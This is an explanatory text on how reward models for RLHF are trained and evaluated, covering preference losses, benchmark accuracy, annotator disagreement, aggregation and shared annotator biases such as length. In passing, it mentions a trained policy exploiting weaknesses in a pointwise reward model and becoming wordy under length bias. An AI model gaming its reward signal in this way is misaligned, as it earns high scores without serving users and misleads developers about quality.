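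For *Llama 2*, Meta set aside 1,000 comparisons from every batch of annotations. On the helpfulness comparisons, its helpfulness reward model was right 63.2% of the time overall, but the figure depended heavily on how strongly the annotators had preferred the winner:

| Annotator's grade | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
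| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% |

The Llama 2 team argued that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for the final assistant. That seems right, since choosing wrongly between two nearly equal answers does little harm.

A reward model's accuracy can be low because annotators disagree with one another. If 75% of people prefer A to B, even a perfect model that always picks A will match only 75% of individual labels. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and its reward models predicted their choices about 72% of the time. By that measure, the models predicted an annotator's choices roughly as well as another annotator would have.

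Comparing accuracy figures from different test sets is therefore misleading. Developers who want a common test use public benchmarks such as RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. It averages accuracy over ordinary chat, harder chat, safety, and reasoning. The best models now score above 95%, probably because the better response is easier to identify in most of its pairs than in pairs of responses from the same assistant.

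### Rankings and graded labels

Each InstructGPT ranking yields up to 36 pairs. When OpenAI took the simplest approach and shuffled the pairs from every prompt into one large dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Each response in a ranking of nine belongs to eight pairs, so one pass could update the model on the same response eight times.

OpenAI solved this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt in the same batch and averaging their losses:

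$$L = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(y_c,\, y_r)} \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

The sum runs over all the pairs in a ranking of $K$ responses. The network now processes each response once, so a ranking of nine responses takes nine passes instead of 72. Dividing by the number of pairs keeps a prompt with nine responses from counting six times as much as a prompt with four. OpenAI reported much better accuracy on held-out pairs after the change.

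A related formula, the Plackett–Luce model, handles the whole ranking at once. It treats the ranking as a series of choices in which the annotator picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. If responses A, B and C have strengths of 9, 3 and 2, the chance that someone ranks them in that order is 9/14 times 3/5, or about 39%. With only two responses, the model is the same as Bradley–Terry. Lambert says that the open Starling models used Plackett–Luce.

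Graded labels raise a different question, because the basic loss uses only the direction of the preference. According to Lambert, almost everyone reduces the grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Meta kept them for *Llama 2* by adding a margin $m$ to the loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r) - m\big)$$

The margin was larger for pairs that the annotators had marked as clearly different. Suppose the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one. Without a margin, the loss is 0.31 and the push to widen the gap is 0.27. With a margin of 1, the loss is 0.69 and the push is 0.5, the same values the basic loss gives when the two scores are equal. Training therefore keeps widening the gap for longer on pairs with a strong preference.

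Meta found that the margin improved the helpfulness reward model, especially on pairs that were easier to tell apart. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3, and Lambert says this was because the gains had shrunk at larger scale. The margin also makes the scores harder to interpret, since the score gap no longer equals the log-odds of winning.

Wang and colleagues tried multiplying the loss by the strength of the preference instead of subtracting a margin. In the HelpSteer2 labels, "slightly better" counts once, "better" twice and "much better" three times, as if the stronger pairs appeared more often in the data. For the earlier pair with scores of 0.2 and 0.5, a "much better" label would raise the push from 0.57 to 1.72. Unlike the margin, this doesn't require a particular gap between the scores when the preference is strong. With the same training pairs and starting model, the reward model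 trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7 on RewardBench, while those trained with the basic loss and the margin loss both scored 91.5. The difference is small and comes from one benchmark, but NVIDIA used the scaled loss again for HelpSteer3.

### A published recipe

NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade, from December 2025, is a useful example because the report includes both the settings and what didn't work. Wang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, and added a layer with a single output. They trained the combined model with the basic Bradley–Terry loss on 82,000 pairs, 256 at a time, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment, and this one is very small, so training changes the starting model gently. The team made one pass through the data, about 320 updates, and found that longer training gave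 no improvement.

For Llama 2 in 2023, Meta also trained for one epoch, with 512 pairs per batch and a maximum learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ for its largest model. The starting model has improved a great deal since then, and the data has changed, but the procedure has stayed much the same.

In NVIDIA's tests, RewardBench scores rose with the size of the starting model, from 92.0 at 7 billion parameters to 93.2 at 14 billion, 93.6 at 32 billion and 95.2 at 72 billion. The smaller reward models gave more weight to a response's style than to its overall quality.

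Two starting models that seemed promising did worse. WorldPM, a version of the 72-billion-parameter model that had already trained on about 15 million preference pairs, was ahead early in training but finished at 94.1, about a point behind the ordinary version. Qwen3 is a newer family trained to reason before answering. Its 14-billion-parameter model scored 46.4 in thinking mode and 91.7 with thinking turned off, compared with 93.2 for the older Qwen2.5 of the same size. NVIDIA's researchers suspect that Qwen3's training focused on mathematics and code at the expense of general human preferences.

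### Other ways to build a reward model

The models described so far are pointwise, meaning they score one response at a time. A pairwise model reads both responses together and predicts which is better, so it can use direct comparisons, such as whether one response includes a step the other leaves out. For CharacterFlywheel, Nie and colleagues trained one model of each kind from Llama 3.1 70B. In the pairwise model's data, they randomly placed the better response first or second, because the model could otherwise have learned to favour one position.

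They used only the pointwise scores to guide reinforcement learning. A pairwise model is awkward here because it doesn't score each response separately. Nemotron-Cascade's training sampled eight responses per prompt, which require eight pointwise scores but 28 comparisons if a pairwise model judges every pair. When Nie's team evaluated new chat models, they calculated win rates with both kinds of model. The pairwise model may not have the weakness that a policy has learned to exploit in the pointwise one. But both were trained from the same starting model on the same preference data, so they probably share some weaknesses.

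Regression is an alternative when annotators have rated each response. The network predicts the rating, and training reduces the squared error. If an annotator rated a response 4 for helpfulness and the model predicts 3.2, the loss is 0.64. The scores have the same meaning for every prompt. On HelpSteer2's 0-to-4 scale, a prediction near 4 means a perfectly helpful response, so a developer can filter data with a single cut-off.

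Comparing regression with Bradley–Terry fairly is difficult, because one needs ratings and the other needs preferences. Wang and colleagues collected both for the same HelpSteer2 responses and trained several kinds of reward model from Llama 3.1 70B:

| Reward model | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry, basic loss | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, loss scaled by preference strength | 92.7 |
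| Regression first, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |
| Pairwise, naming the better response | 90.0 |
| Pairwise, writing a reason and then naming the better response | 88.1 |

Regression and the scaled Bradley–Terry loss performed almost equally well, so the choice between them matters less than using all the information in the labels. Combining them worked best, probably because ratings and preferences record different things. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. Ratings also don't substitute well for preferences. In early experiments, the researchers created preference pairs from the differences between ratings, and Bradley–Terry models trained on these pairs did comparatively poorly.

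A simpler option treats each response as a separate example labelled "won" or "lost" and trains a classifier to predict the label. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* found that classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry models in tests on two datasets, again with a reward model in place of human annotators. Deployed systems do not appear to have adopted this approach. A similar loss suits user reactions, since each concerns only one response.

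### Models that write a critique first

The last row of the table above shows an early attempt at a generative reward model. Wang's team trained the model to imitate annotators' written reasons, and it did worse than a model that only named the winner. They thought the model might learn the reasons for a preference better on its own than by copying people's explanations, but warned that 6,600 examples were too few to settle the question.

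Later work replaced imitation with reinforcement learning. The model writes a critique in its own words and is rewarded when its judgment matches the annotators' preference. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues trained a generative model this way and a Bradley–Terry model, both on the full dataset. They tested them on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which measure how well a judge can tell good answers from flawed ones. The generative model scored 82.7 on RM-Bench and 75.1 on JudgeBench, compared with 78.5 and 68.9 for the Bradley–Terry model. The gaps narrow when each model is trained on its best subset of the data, with the generative model scoring 84.2 against 82.4 on RM-Bench and 75.1 against 73.7 on JudgeBench.

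The two models had different starting points, so the critique may not explain the whole gap. The researchers first tried the generative method on Llama 3.3 70B, the Bradley–Terry model's starting point, but it failed. It worked only after they switched to a related 49-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason. NVIDIA saw the opposite with Qwen3, where reasoning models made worse scalar reward models.

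The main objection to generative reward models is the computation they require. A scalar model needs about as much computation as generating one token, while a critique can take hundreds of tokens. The HelpSteer3 team put the difference at more than 100 times per judgment. Averaging 32 judgments raised the full-data model's JudgeBench score from 75.1 to 78.6, but multiplied the computation by another 32. In 2025, the team considered generative models much less practical for RLHF for this reason. NVIDIA and DeepSeek both went on to use them in training in 2026, so some developers evidently now consider the extra computation worthwhile.

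Another objection is that matching the annotators' verdict is a weak test of a critique, because there are only two possible verdicts and a coin flip earns the reward half the time. This helps explain why Wang and colleagues at Alibaba found flawed critiques behind many correct verdicts, including 44% of those from one 7-billion-parameter model. Mathematics problems had almost none of these lucky successes, because a wrong argument rarely leads to the right number.

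To fix this, the Alibaba team added a bonus when the critique made the same main points as a human one. A wrong verdict still earned nothing, however good the critique looked. An AI model, GPT-5 mini, extracted and compared the main points. This method correctly judged about 86% of the 49 critiques that the researchers had checked by hand. When they asked GPT-5 mini directly whether each critique was sound, it was right only 49% of the time.

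Two small reward models trained with the bonus predicted annotators' preferences better than versions rewarded only for the verdict. Human reasons therefore seem more useful for checking the model's critique than as text for it to copy. Written reasons are expensive to collect, so the team also trained a separate model to predict the bonus for pairs that had only labels.

### Does higher accuracy produce a better assistant?

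Developers choose reward models largely by accuracy, although their goal is a better policy. The *Llama 2* team argued that, other things being equal, making the reward model more accurate directly improves the assistant.

Later results suggest this is too optimistic. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues trained the same starting policy, Llama 3.3 70B, with each of three reward models and tested the results on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts scored by an AI judge. The policy scored 62.4 before training. The reward model with the highest RM-Bench score, 82.4, raised this only to 69.8. A reward model that scored 79.9 on RM-Bench raised it to 87.0, and an older one that scored 70.7 raised it to 80.7. Choosing by RM-Bench alone would therefore have selected the reward model that helped least, though the comparison isn't perfect, since each reward model came with its own set of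 training prompts and the AI judge has its own biases.

Two reward models can get the same share of pairs right while learning different things. Li and colleagues trained two on separate halves of their altered captions. The models had similar benchmark accuracy but differed by 6.4 points at spotting invented details. A third model, trained on the captioning system's own mistakes, was better at choosing captions without invented details, yet scored lower on every reward benchmark. Its training pairs contained errors like those it would have to catch, while the benchmarks tested many other things.

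Lambert calls benchmark accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", because it stands in for the quality of the trained policy, which stands in for what people want. It's still useful for ruling out poor reward models. In NVIDIA's work on Nemotron-Cascade, Wang and colleagues found that reward models with low RewardBench scores usually produced poor policies, but that the highest-scoring model did not always produce the best one. To choose among the reward models that score well, a developer has to train a policy with each and compare the responses.

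## What happens when annotators disagree

A reward model usually gives each response a single score, but the people it learns from often disagree about which response is better. InstructGPT's annotators, who had passed a screening test, agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group from the same vendors without the test, and they agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening doesn't seem to have raised agreement. In Stiennon's earlier summarization project, OpenAI's own researchers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

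Agreement is often lower elsewhere. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) puts the usual range at 60–70% and cites about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers who labelled the company's data. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) also reports 63% agreement, among three annotators with PhDs who ranked research reports independently.

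### The accuracy ceiling

Disagreement limits accuracy on a test with one label per pair, because even a perfect model matches only the share $m$ of people who prefer the more popular response. Two randomly chosen people agree with probability

$$m^2 + (1-m)^2$$

If $m$ is 84% for every pair, two annotators agree 73% of the time, and a perfect model scores 84%. Two annotators also agree 73% of the time if all annotators agree on 46% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, but then a perfect model scores only 73%. These are the two extremes, so if the agreement rate is 73%, a perfect model scores between 73% and 84%. If the rate is 63%, it scores between 63% and 75%.

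InstructGPT's reward models were about 72% accurate, which may therefore have been close to the highest achievable accuracy or more than ten points below it. The agreement rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

Collecting several judgments per pair gives a better estimate. *TASTE* (2026) describes a dataset in which panels of five designers compared AI-generated graphic designs. On average, 74.1% of the panel sided with the majority, so a model that always picked the majority's choice would match that share of individual votes. The paper also calculates a ceiling of 76.7% for predicting the majority itself, which is the score of a model that is right whenever the panel has a clear preference and guesses whenever it is split. This ceiling implies that the panel was split on about 47% of pairs. *TASTE* recommends treating any accuracy above 78% on this data as suspect, because the most likely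 explanations are leaked test data or faulty labels.

A low score doesn't prove that a model can't do better, however. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. All ten stayed below 0.74 on ROC-AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Oprea and Bâra link these scores to subtle and inconsistent labels. But when they added four simple features, including response length and a toxicity score, the best model reached 0.84, so the labels evidently contained more usable information than the original models had captured.

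### Mistakes, close calls and real differences

Two conflicting labels can mean that someone made a mistake, that the responses were almost equally good, or that the annotators want different things. The labels alone don't show which.

Wang and colleagues at Fudan University looked for labelling mistakes by training ten reward models on HH-RLHF, with the data in a different order each time. For each pair, they measured the gap between the two scores by subtracting the rejected response's score from the chosen response's, and averaged it across the ten models. The average gap was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected response higher even though they had trained on the opposite label. In one of these pairs, a user asked how to study efficiently for a test. The annotator chose "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of sensible advice,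 and the average gap was −5.86. The gap was only 0.003 in a close call, where a user wanted help with an outdoor running routine and both responses asked what kind.

To check the method, the researchers had GPT-4 label a separate set of pairs. It agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the largest positive gaps, 54.4% of those with gaps near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the most negative gaps. The researchers recommend reversing the labels that look wrong. They also recommend softening the ambiguous ones so that the model doesn't learn a confident preference from them.

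Reversing labels is risky, because a negative gap only shows that a label is unusual. If a tenth of annotators consistently prefer very short answers, models trained mostly on other people's choices will mark many of those annotators' labels as errors. GPT-4's judgments may also reflect the majority's taste, so their agreement with the models doesn't prove those labels are wrong.

Reading the disputed pairs gives a better idea of why people differ. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, used MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which both have several annotators per pair. They set aside pairs on which everyone was undecided or had only a slight preference. Annotators still disagreed about the winner in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers then coded the causes by hand in a sample from each dataset. Some of the causes were:

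| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Annotators can disagree about a pair for more than one reason. Under "errors", one annotator may have missed a false statement or thought it mattered less than another did. Most of the other disagreements are about taste or need. For example, when a user asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift necklace, one response was 356 words long and the other was 53, and neither length is a mistake. Moral disagreement was most visible in judgments about refusals, such as whether an assistant should describe any acceptable way to physically discipline a pet.

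These figures understate how many comparisons are close calls, because the researchers had already removed many of them. Asking the same person twice is a more direct way to find them. In the three-day retest described earlier, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that people preferred the same response again 73.9% of the time if they had called it "much better" and 58.6% of the time if they had called it "slightly better". The second figure is a rough estimate, based on 17 of 29 comparisons, but it suggests that many slight preferences don't last three days.

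*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some labels reflect no preference at all. Annotators have to choose an answer, and may form a view only because they were asked for one. Collecting more of these labels wouldn't reveal a majority opinion, because the annotators had no opinion beforehand.

Discussion can resolve some disagreements. In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, agreement among the PhD annotators rose from 63% to about 85% after they discussed their differences. Some had probably missed something that a colleague pointed out, but others may have just given way, so the increase doesn't precisely measure how many disagreements came from mistakes.

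### Meta's experiment with three annotators

Nie and colleagues at Meta tested how much disagreement matters in training and testing a reward model. They took preference pairs from CharacterFlywheel's user traffic and had three annotators judge each pair independently. They made three training sets from the labels. The first contained only the pairs on which all three annotators agreed, the second every label, including contradictory ones, and the third one randomly chosen label per pair. They trained a pointwise and a pairwise reward model on each set and tested the models on held-out pairs with one random label and on unanimous pairs.

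| Training labels | Pointwise, single labels | Pointwise, unanimous pairs | Pairwise, single labels | Pairwise, unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained baseline) | 59.0% | 66.8% | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| All labels | 58.9% | 70.6% | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% | 60.7% | 72.5% |

Training the pointwise model seems to have achieved almost nothing when measured on single labels, but the same models improved by about four points on pairs where all annotators agreed. Nie and colleagues conclude that single labels are too noisy to show whether a reward model has improved.

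Annotator disagreement limits a reward model's measured accuracy and can hide improvements. Suppose annotators agree unanimously on half of the test pairs and split two to one on the other half. If each pair is scored against one randomly chosen label, a model that always predicts the majority choice is expected to score 67% on the split pairs and 83% overall. A four-point gain on the unanimous pairs raises overall accuracy by only two points, which sampling noise can easily obscure.

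Testing only on unanimous pairs also has drawbacks. Three annotators will all agree a quarter of the time even when the wider population is evenly split, so the test set will still include some contested pairs. It will also leave out most of the pairs on which groups of people have different preferences, so a reward model could score very well while always matching the preferences of the same group when groups disagree.

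Annotator agreement in the training data made little difference. The pointwise model trained on one random label per pair scored 71.0% on unanimous pairs, compared with 70.9% for the one trained only on unanimous pairs. This makes sense because the majority's labels outweigh the dissenting ones over many similar pairs, so most of the noise cancels out as long as it doesn't consistently favour one kind of response.

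In practice, it seems best to buy one label for most training pairs and several for each test pair. Nie's team limits the finding to subjective judgments, in this case how engaging a response is, and says that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement. On a factual question, two hurried annotators can outvote the one who looked up the answer. In their privacy study, Tamber and colleagues similarly collected more annotations for test pairs, with at least two for each training pair and three for each test pair, and added more when there was no clear majority.

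### What averaging does to conflicting preferences

Random annotation errors tend to cancel out, but real differences in annotators' preferences don't. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 0 for B, −0.31 for A and −1.55 for C, so B scores highest even though 60% of annotators prefer A to B.

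| Comparison | Actual result | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 42% |
| A beats C | 60% | 78% |
| B beats C | 100% | 82% |

Most people prefer A to B, but the reward model ranks B first. Three scores can't reproduce all three win rates, so training settles on a compromise. At the best fit, each response's predicted wins add up to its actual wins:

$$\sum_{b} \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_{b} P(a \text{ beats } b)$$

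The sum on the left is larger for a response with a higher score, so the response with the highest average win rate also has the highest score. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, for an average of 70%, while A averages 60%.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that this holds in general. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, data is unlimited, and every response has its own score, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by average win rate. This is essentially the Borda count from voting theory, which gives a candidate a point for each rival that a voter ranks below them. A real reward model has limited data and uses one network for all prompts, so it will follow this rule only approximately.

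B may well be the better choice here, since nobody ranks it last and 40% of people rank A last. But the result depends on which responses the developer happened to include. Without C, A would win. A would also win if the dataset contained enough direct comparisons between A and B to outweigh the rest.

Under the Borda count, people can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% majority pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 0.4 and A would come first with 0.6. Paid annotators have little reason to do this, but members of the public might if they know their votes will shape a chatbot's political answers.

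A more serious problem is that comparisons don't show how much a choice matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from wealthy families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 20% of users are low-income students who each gain 10 points from the information, and the other 80% each lose 1 point because it annoys them. The average gain is 1.2 points per user, but the information loses 80% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to give higher scores to responses that leave it out.

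No method can fix this from comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that any algorithm that uses only the winner of each comparison will, in some cases, rank options incorrectly by average benefit. Numerical ratings can help, because regression on them recovers the average, but only if people use the scale in the same way. Ratings also give more influence to people with extreme views, which could be dangerous.

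Averaging is harmless when annotators' judgments vary randomly by the same amount for every response, because the learned ranking then matches the ranking by average benefit. Disagreement from careless clicks and close calls often roughly meets this condition, but disagreement from a preference that a fifth of users share, and that mainly affects one kind of response, does not.

### Who the annotators are

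If averaging favours the majority, the choice of annotators matters. To test whether the preferences of InstructGPT's annotators carried over to other people, Ouyang and colleagues divided the annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the fifth group's preferences with 69.6% accuracy, slightly below the 72.4% for annotators whose labels were in the training data. But all five groups came from the same small, screened team, so the result shows little about the wider public.

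A different pool of annotators can give quite different labels. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared the crowdworkers and experts who judged the same MultiPref pairs. The two groups disagreed substantially about individual pairs but ranked the six models in the dataset identically. Six models are easy to rank, though, and the paper estimates that the same amount of disagreement would change a ranking of ten models 86% of the time. A reward model learns from individual pairs, so the two groups could produce different reward models even when their rankings agree.

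Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited a much broader group for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries chatted with 21 language models, often about values or controversial subjects, and rated the responses. The models are now obsolete, but their rankings depended noticeably on who was rating them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among people in the US than it did overall, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Rankings also varied by topic. Claude 2 did well in ordinary conversations but poorly in controversial ones.

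Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that people liked less on average. Letting 100 white Americans vote seemed to work at least as well for the US population as a whole as letting a representative 100 vote, but it left non-white participants worse off, which an overall average would have hidden. No choice could have pleased most people, since even the most popular model won only 45% of the time when Americans saw it alongside three others.

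PRISM's participants all spoke English and leaned white, Western and educated. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes PRISM's successor, Meta's Community Alignment dataset. The team first surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among responses to everyday requests, such as help with travel or writing. The responses were based on two scales familiar to professional survey writers, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from security to self-expression.

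In all five countries, most people's choices fell near the middle of both scales, but a substantial share fell clearly towards each combination of extremes. Nationality is therefore a poor guide to what a particular person wants. The researchers wrote the responses to differ in values, though, so the survey probably overstates how much these differences matter in ordinary conversations, such as one about a spreadsheet.

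The dataset contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators, and two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses, which is enough to tell a narrow majority from a consensus. Earlier datasets rarely allow this. HH-RLHF and PRISM have one annotator per prompt.

### Predicting a range of scores

One remedy is to have the reward model predict how much people will disagree. In the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues call distributional preference learning, the model outputs an average score $\mu$ and a spread $s$ for each response. The chance that A beats B is then

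$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's average is 1 point higher and both spreads are 0.5, A wins 92% of the time. If both spreads are 2, A wins only 64% of the time. The model can therefore represent a divisive response without pretending that it's mediocre. Another version of the method predicts a probability for each of several possible scores.

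A developer can use the spread to be cautious. Suppose one response has an average score of 3 and a spread of 2, and another has an average of 2 and a spread of 0.5. The first response's score at the first percentile, near the bottom of its range, is −1.7, compared with 0.8 for the second, so a cautious developer would choose the second despite its lower average.

The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, where some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They combined these judgments into one dataset without showing the model which question each annotator had answered. They then gave the model pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick an assistant into giving harmful help, and counted how often it scored the harmful response higher.

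| Reward model | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both kinds of label | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, both kinds, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, both kinds, first-percentile score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from using the bottom of the predicted range, not from predicting a distribution alone. This penalizes responses that are helpful by one standard and harmful by the other. Such caution is appropriate for jailbreaks, but elsewhere it could produce bland answers, since jokes and strong opinions nearly always have a wide spread of scores.

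Standard reward models are bad at recognising divisive pairs. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues measured how often models could tell pairs that strongly divided annotators from pairs that did not. Bradley–Terry models trained on majority labels were right 46–48% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on every individual label didn't help. It made the MultiPref model less confident even about pairs on which people agreed, lowering its average probability for the preferred response from 0.79 to 0.67.

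The team's own mean-and-spread model also learned from ties and from the strength of each preference. It identified divisive pairs 58–62% of the time and predicted preferences as accurately as the standard models. A version that predicted the full distribution of HelpSteer2's five-point ratings reached 65%. That might be enough to flag pairs for human review, but it's too unreliable to decide automatically which prompts are controversial.

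*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains models of this kind on four datasets, using the split among annotators as the label. If three out of four people chose A, the model learns from a label of 0.75 instead of 1.

### Separate and personal reward models

Another option is to train a separate reward model for each group. In the simple example in the table above, the model trained only on helpfulness labels scored helpfulness more accurately than the one trained on all the labels, and the model trained only on harmlessness labels was much harder to fool. A developer can then decide openly how to combine the two scores, whereas pooled training would have set the balance by accident.

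This works when the groups are easy to define, as they are when annotators answer different questions, but groups of people are harder to define. Meta's survey suggests that a model for each country would still average over large differences within that country, and smaller groups leave less data for each model. The developer also has to work out each user's group, which may mean guessing their religion or politics from a chat.

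Personal reward models avoid groups by predicting one user's preferences from a profile or past choices. General reward models often mispredict individual preferences. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a general 7-billion-parameter reward model predicted individual users' preferences correctly 66% of the time for art and entertainment, 72% for lifestyle and 75% for society and culture. It did better than chance probably because many personal preferences are widely shared. The paper reports that larger models were not reliably better, as one would expect if the errors come from a lack of information about the user.

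Information about each annotator's preferences is scarce. The median PRISM participant had 6 conversations, and the median Community Alignment annotator had 26, with 67 comparisons. A reward model could learn from this much data that someone likes short answers, but probably not how they would want an assistant to discuss a bereavement.

The AI judge in Tamber's privacy study receives each annotator's explanation instead of an average, so it keeps individual views without needing a separate model for each person. For example, the explanations can show that two people objected to a message because it mentioned a diagnosis, while a third didn't mind. However, this method requires human annotations for every training prompt, and the judge must still combine conflicting views into one score.

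Personalization also raises the question of which preferences an assistant should satisfy. Kirk and colleagues point out that people may want things that are bad for them, such as a chatbot that seems more human than it is, or things that conflict with other people's interests. A personal reward model would learn these preferences as readily as harmless ones, such as a preference for bullet points.

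### The case for one shared standard

For some disagreements, it's better to decide on an answer and train every annotator to apply it. If one annotator thinks a drug dose is safe and another knows it isn't, the developer should correct the label rather than keep a misleading spread of scores. Clear guidelines can also settle questions that have no single right answer but need a consistent one, such as whether a character should stay in role when a user asks if it's human.

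Consistency also helps the reward model learn over time. As Meta added new batches of annotations to CharacterFlywheel's training data, the reward models improved on the new batches without getting noticeably worse on the old ones. Nie and colleagues attribute this to their decision to change the annotation guidelines as little as possible. New labels would have contradicted earlier ones if the meaning of "engaging" had changed every month.

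Refusals are probably the clearest case for a policy, because averaging the views of annotators who want an answer and those who want a refusal doesn't produce a sensible middle course. *Diverging Preferences* gives two examples of consistent rules: refusing if any annotator considers the request unsafe, and asking for clarification when a prompt is ambiguous.

A developer who adopts such a rule also has to build it into the scoring. Zhang and colleagues examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests scored by an AI judge. On the 21 prompts where some models complied and others refused, the judge always preferred compliance. When a model asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, it lost in five out of six cases. A model that followed a rule to refuse or to ask for clarification would have scored worse for doing what its developer intended.

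Annotators can still disagree with a shared standard, which someone has to choose. Those who follow detailed guidelines may agree 90% of the time because some of them are applying the guidelines over their own judgment. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend that developers disclose individual disagreements before combining the labels. According to *Whose Gold?*, few public datasets keep each annotator's label, and HelpSteer2 originally came with only combined ratings. Zhang's team had to release the individual annotations separately before outsiders could study who had disagreed with whom.

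## How annotators' tastes distort the score

A taste that most annotators share is harder to notice than one they disagree on, because it doesn't produce conflicting labels. If nearly all of them slightly favour long answers, confident answers or answers that take the user's side, the reward model learns to score those traits as if they were quality.

### Why a shared taste survives averaging

Suppose two responses are equally good but one is longer. If annotators choose between them at random, the longer one wins about half the time. Its share of wins is typically within five percentage points of 50% with 100 labels and within half a point with 10,000, so the two responses end up with almost equal scores.

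Now suppose every annotator slightly prefers longer responses, so the longer response wins 55% of the time. With more labels, the measured share again approaches its true value, which is now 55%, and the score gap approaches ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Collecting more data measures this bias more precisely but doesn't remove it.

Random mistakes also distort the score. If people prefer A to B 80% of the time but click the wrong button on 10% of pairs, A wins 74% of the labels and the gap between their scores shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05. A still scores higher, but a taste that annotators share can reverse the order. If A is better by 0.15 points but B is longer, a taste for length that adds 0.20 points to B's score puts B ahead.

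Checking that annotators agree doesn't reveal a taste they share. Three annotators who all like emojis will agree that the response with more emojis is better, so a reward model that has learned their taste will pass even a test like Meta's, which uses pairs on which all the annotators agreed.

The shared influence may also come from working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained stress could change what annotators reward, for example by making them favour responses that offer immediate, strong emotional validation. Some annotators may rank chatbot answers one week and review disturbing content for the same vendor the next. Ordinary fluctuations would average out, but a shift in one direction over several months would not. Shared conditions could also make annotators' errors correlated, so that each extra label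 adds less information. If the correlation between labels is 0.1, 100 labels give about as much information as nine independent ones. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it but no data. Testing it on existing datasets would be difficult because they rarely record annotators' workload, breaks or earlier tasks.

### Length

A preference for longer responses is probably the best-known bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies by Singhal and others, which found that reward scores rose with length and that the trained policies became wordy. The bias in the labels can be small. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, Oprea and Bâra found that chosen responses were on average only 16 characters, or about three words, longer than rejected ones. Length still helped to predict annotators' choices. Adding it as a separate feature raised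 the ROC-AUC of Oprea and Bâra's best model from 0.74 to 0.77, while adding a toxicity score raised it to 0.80.

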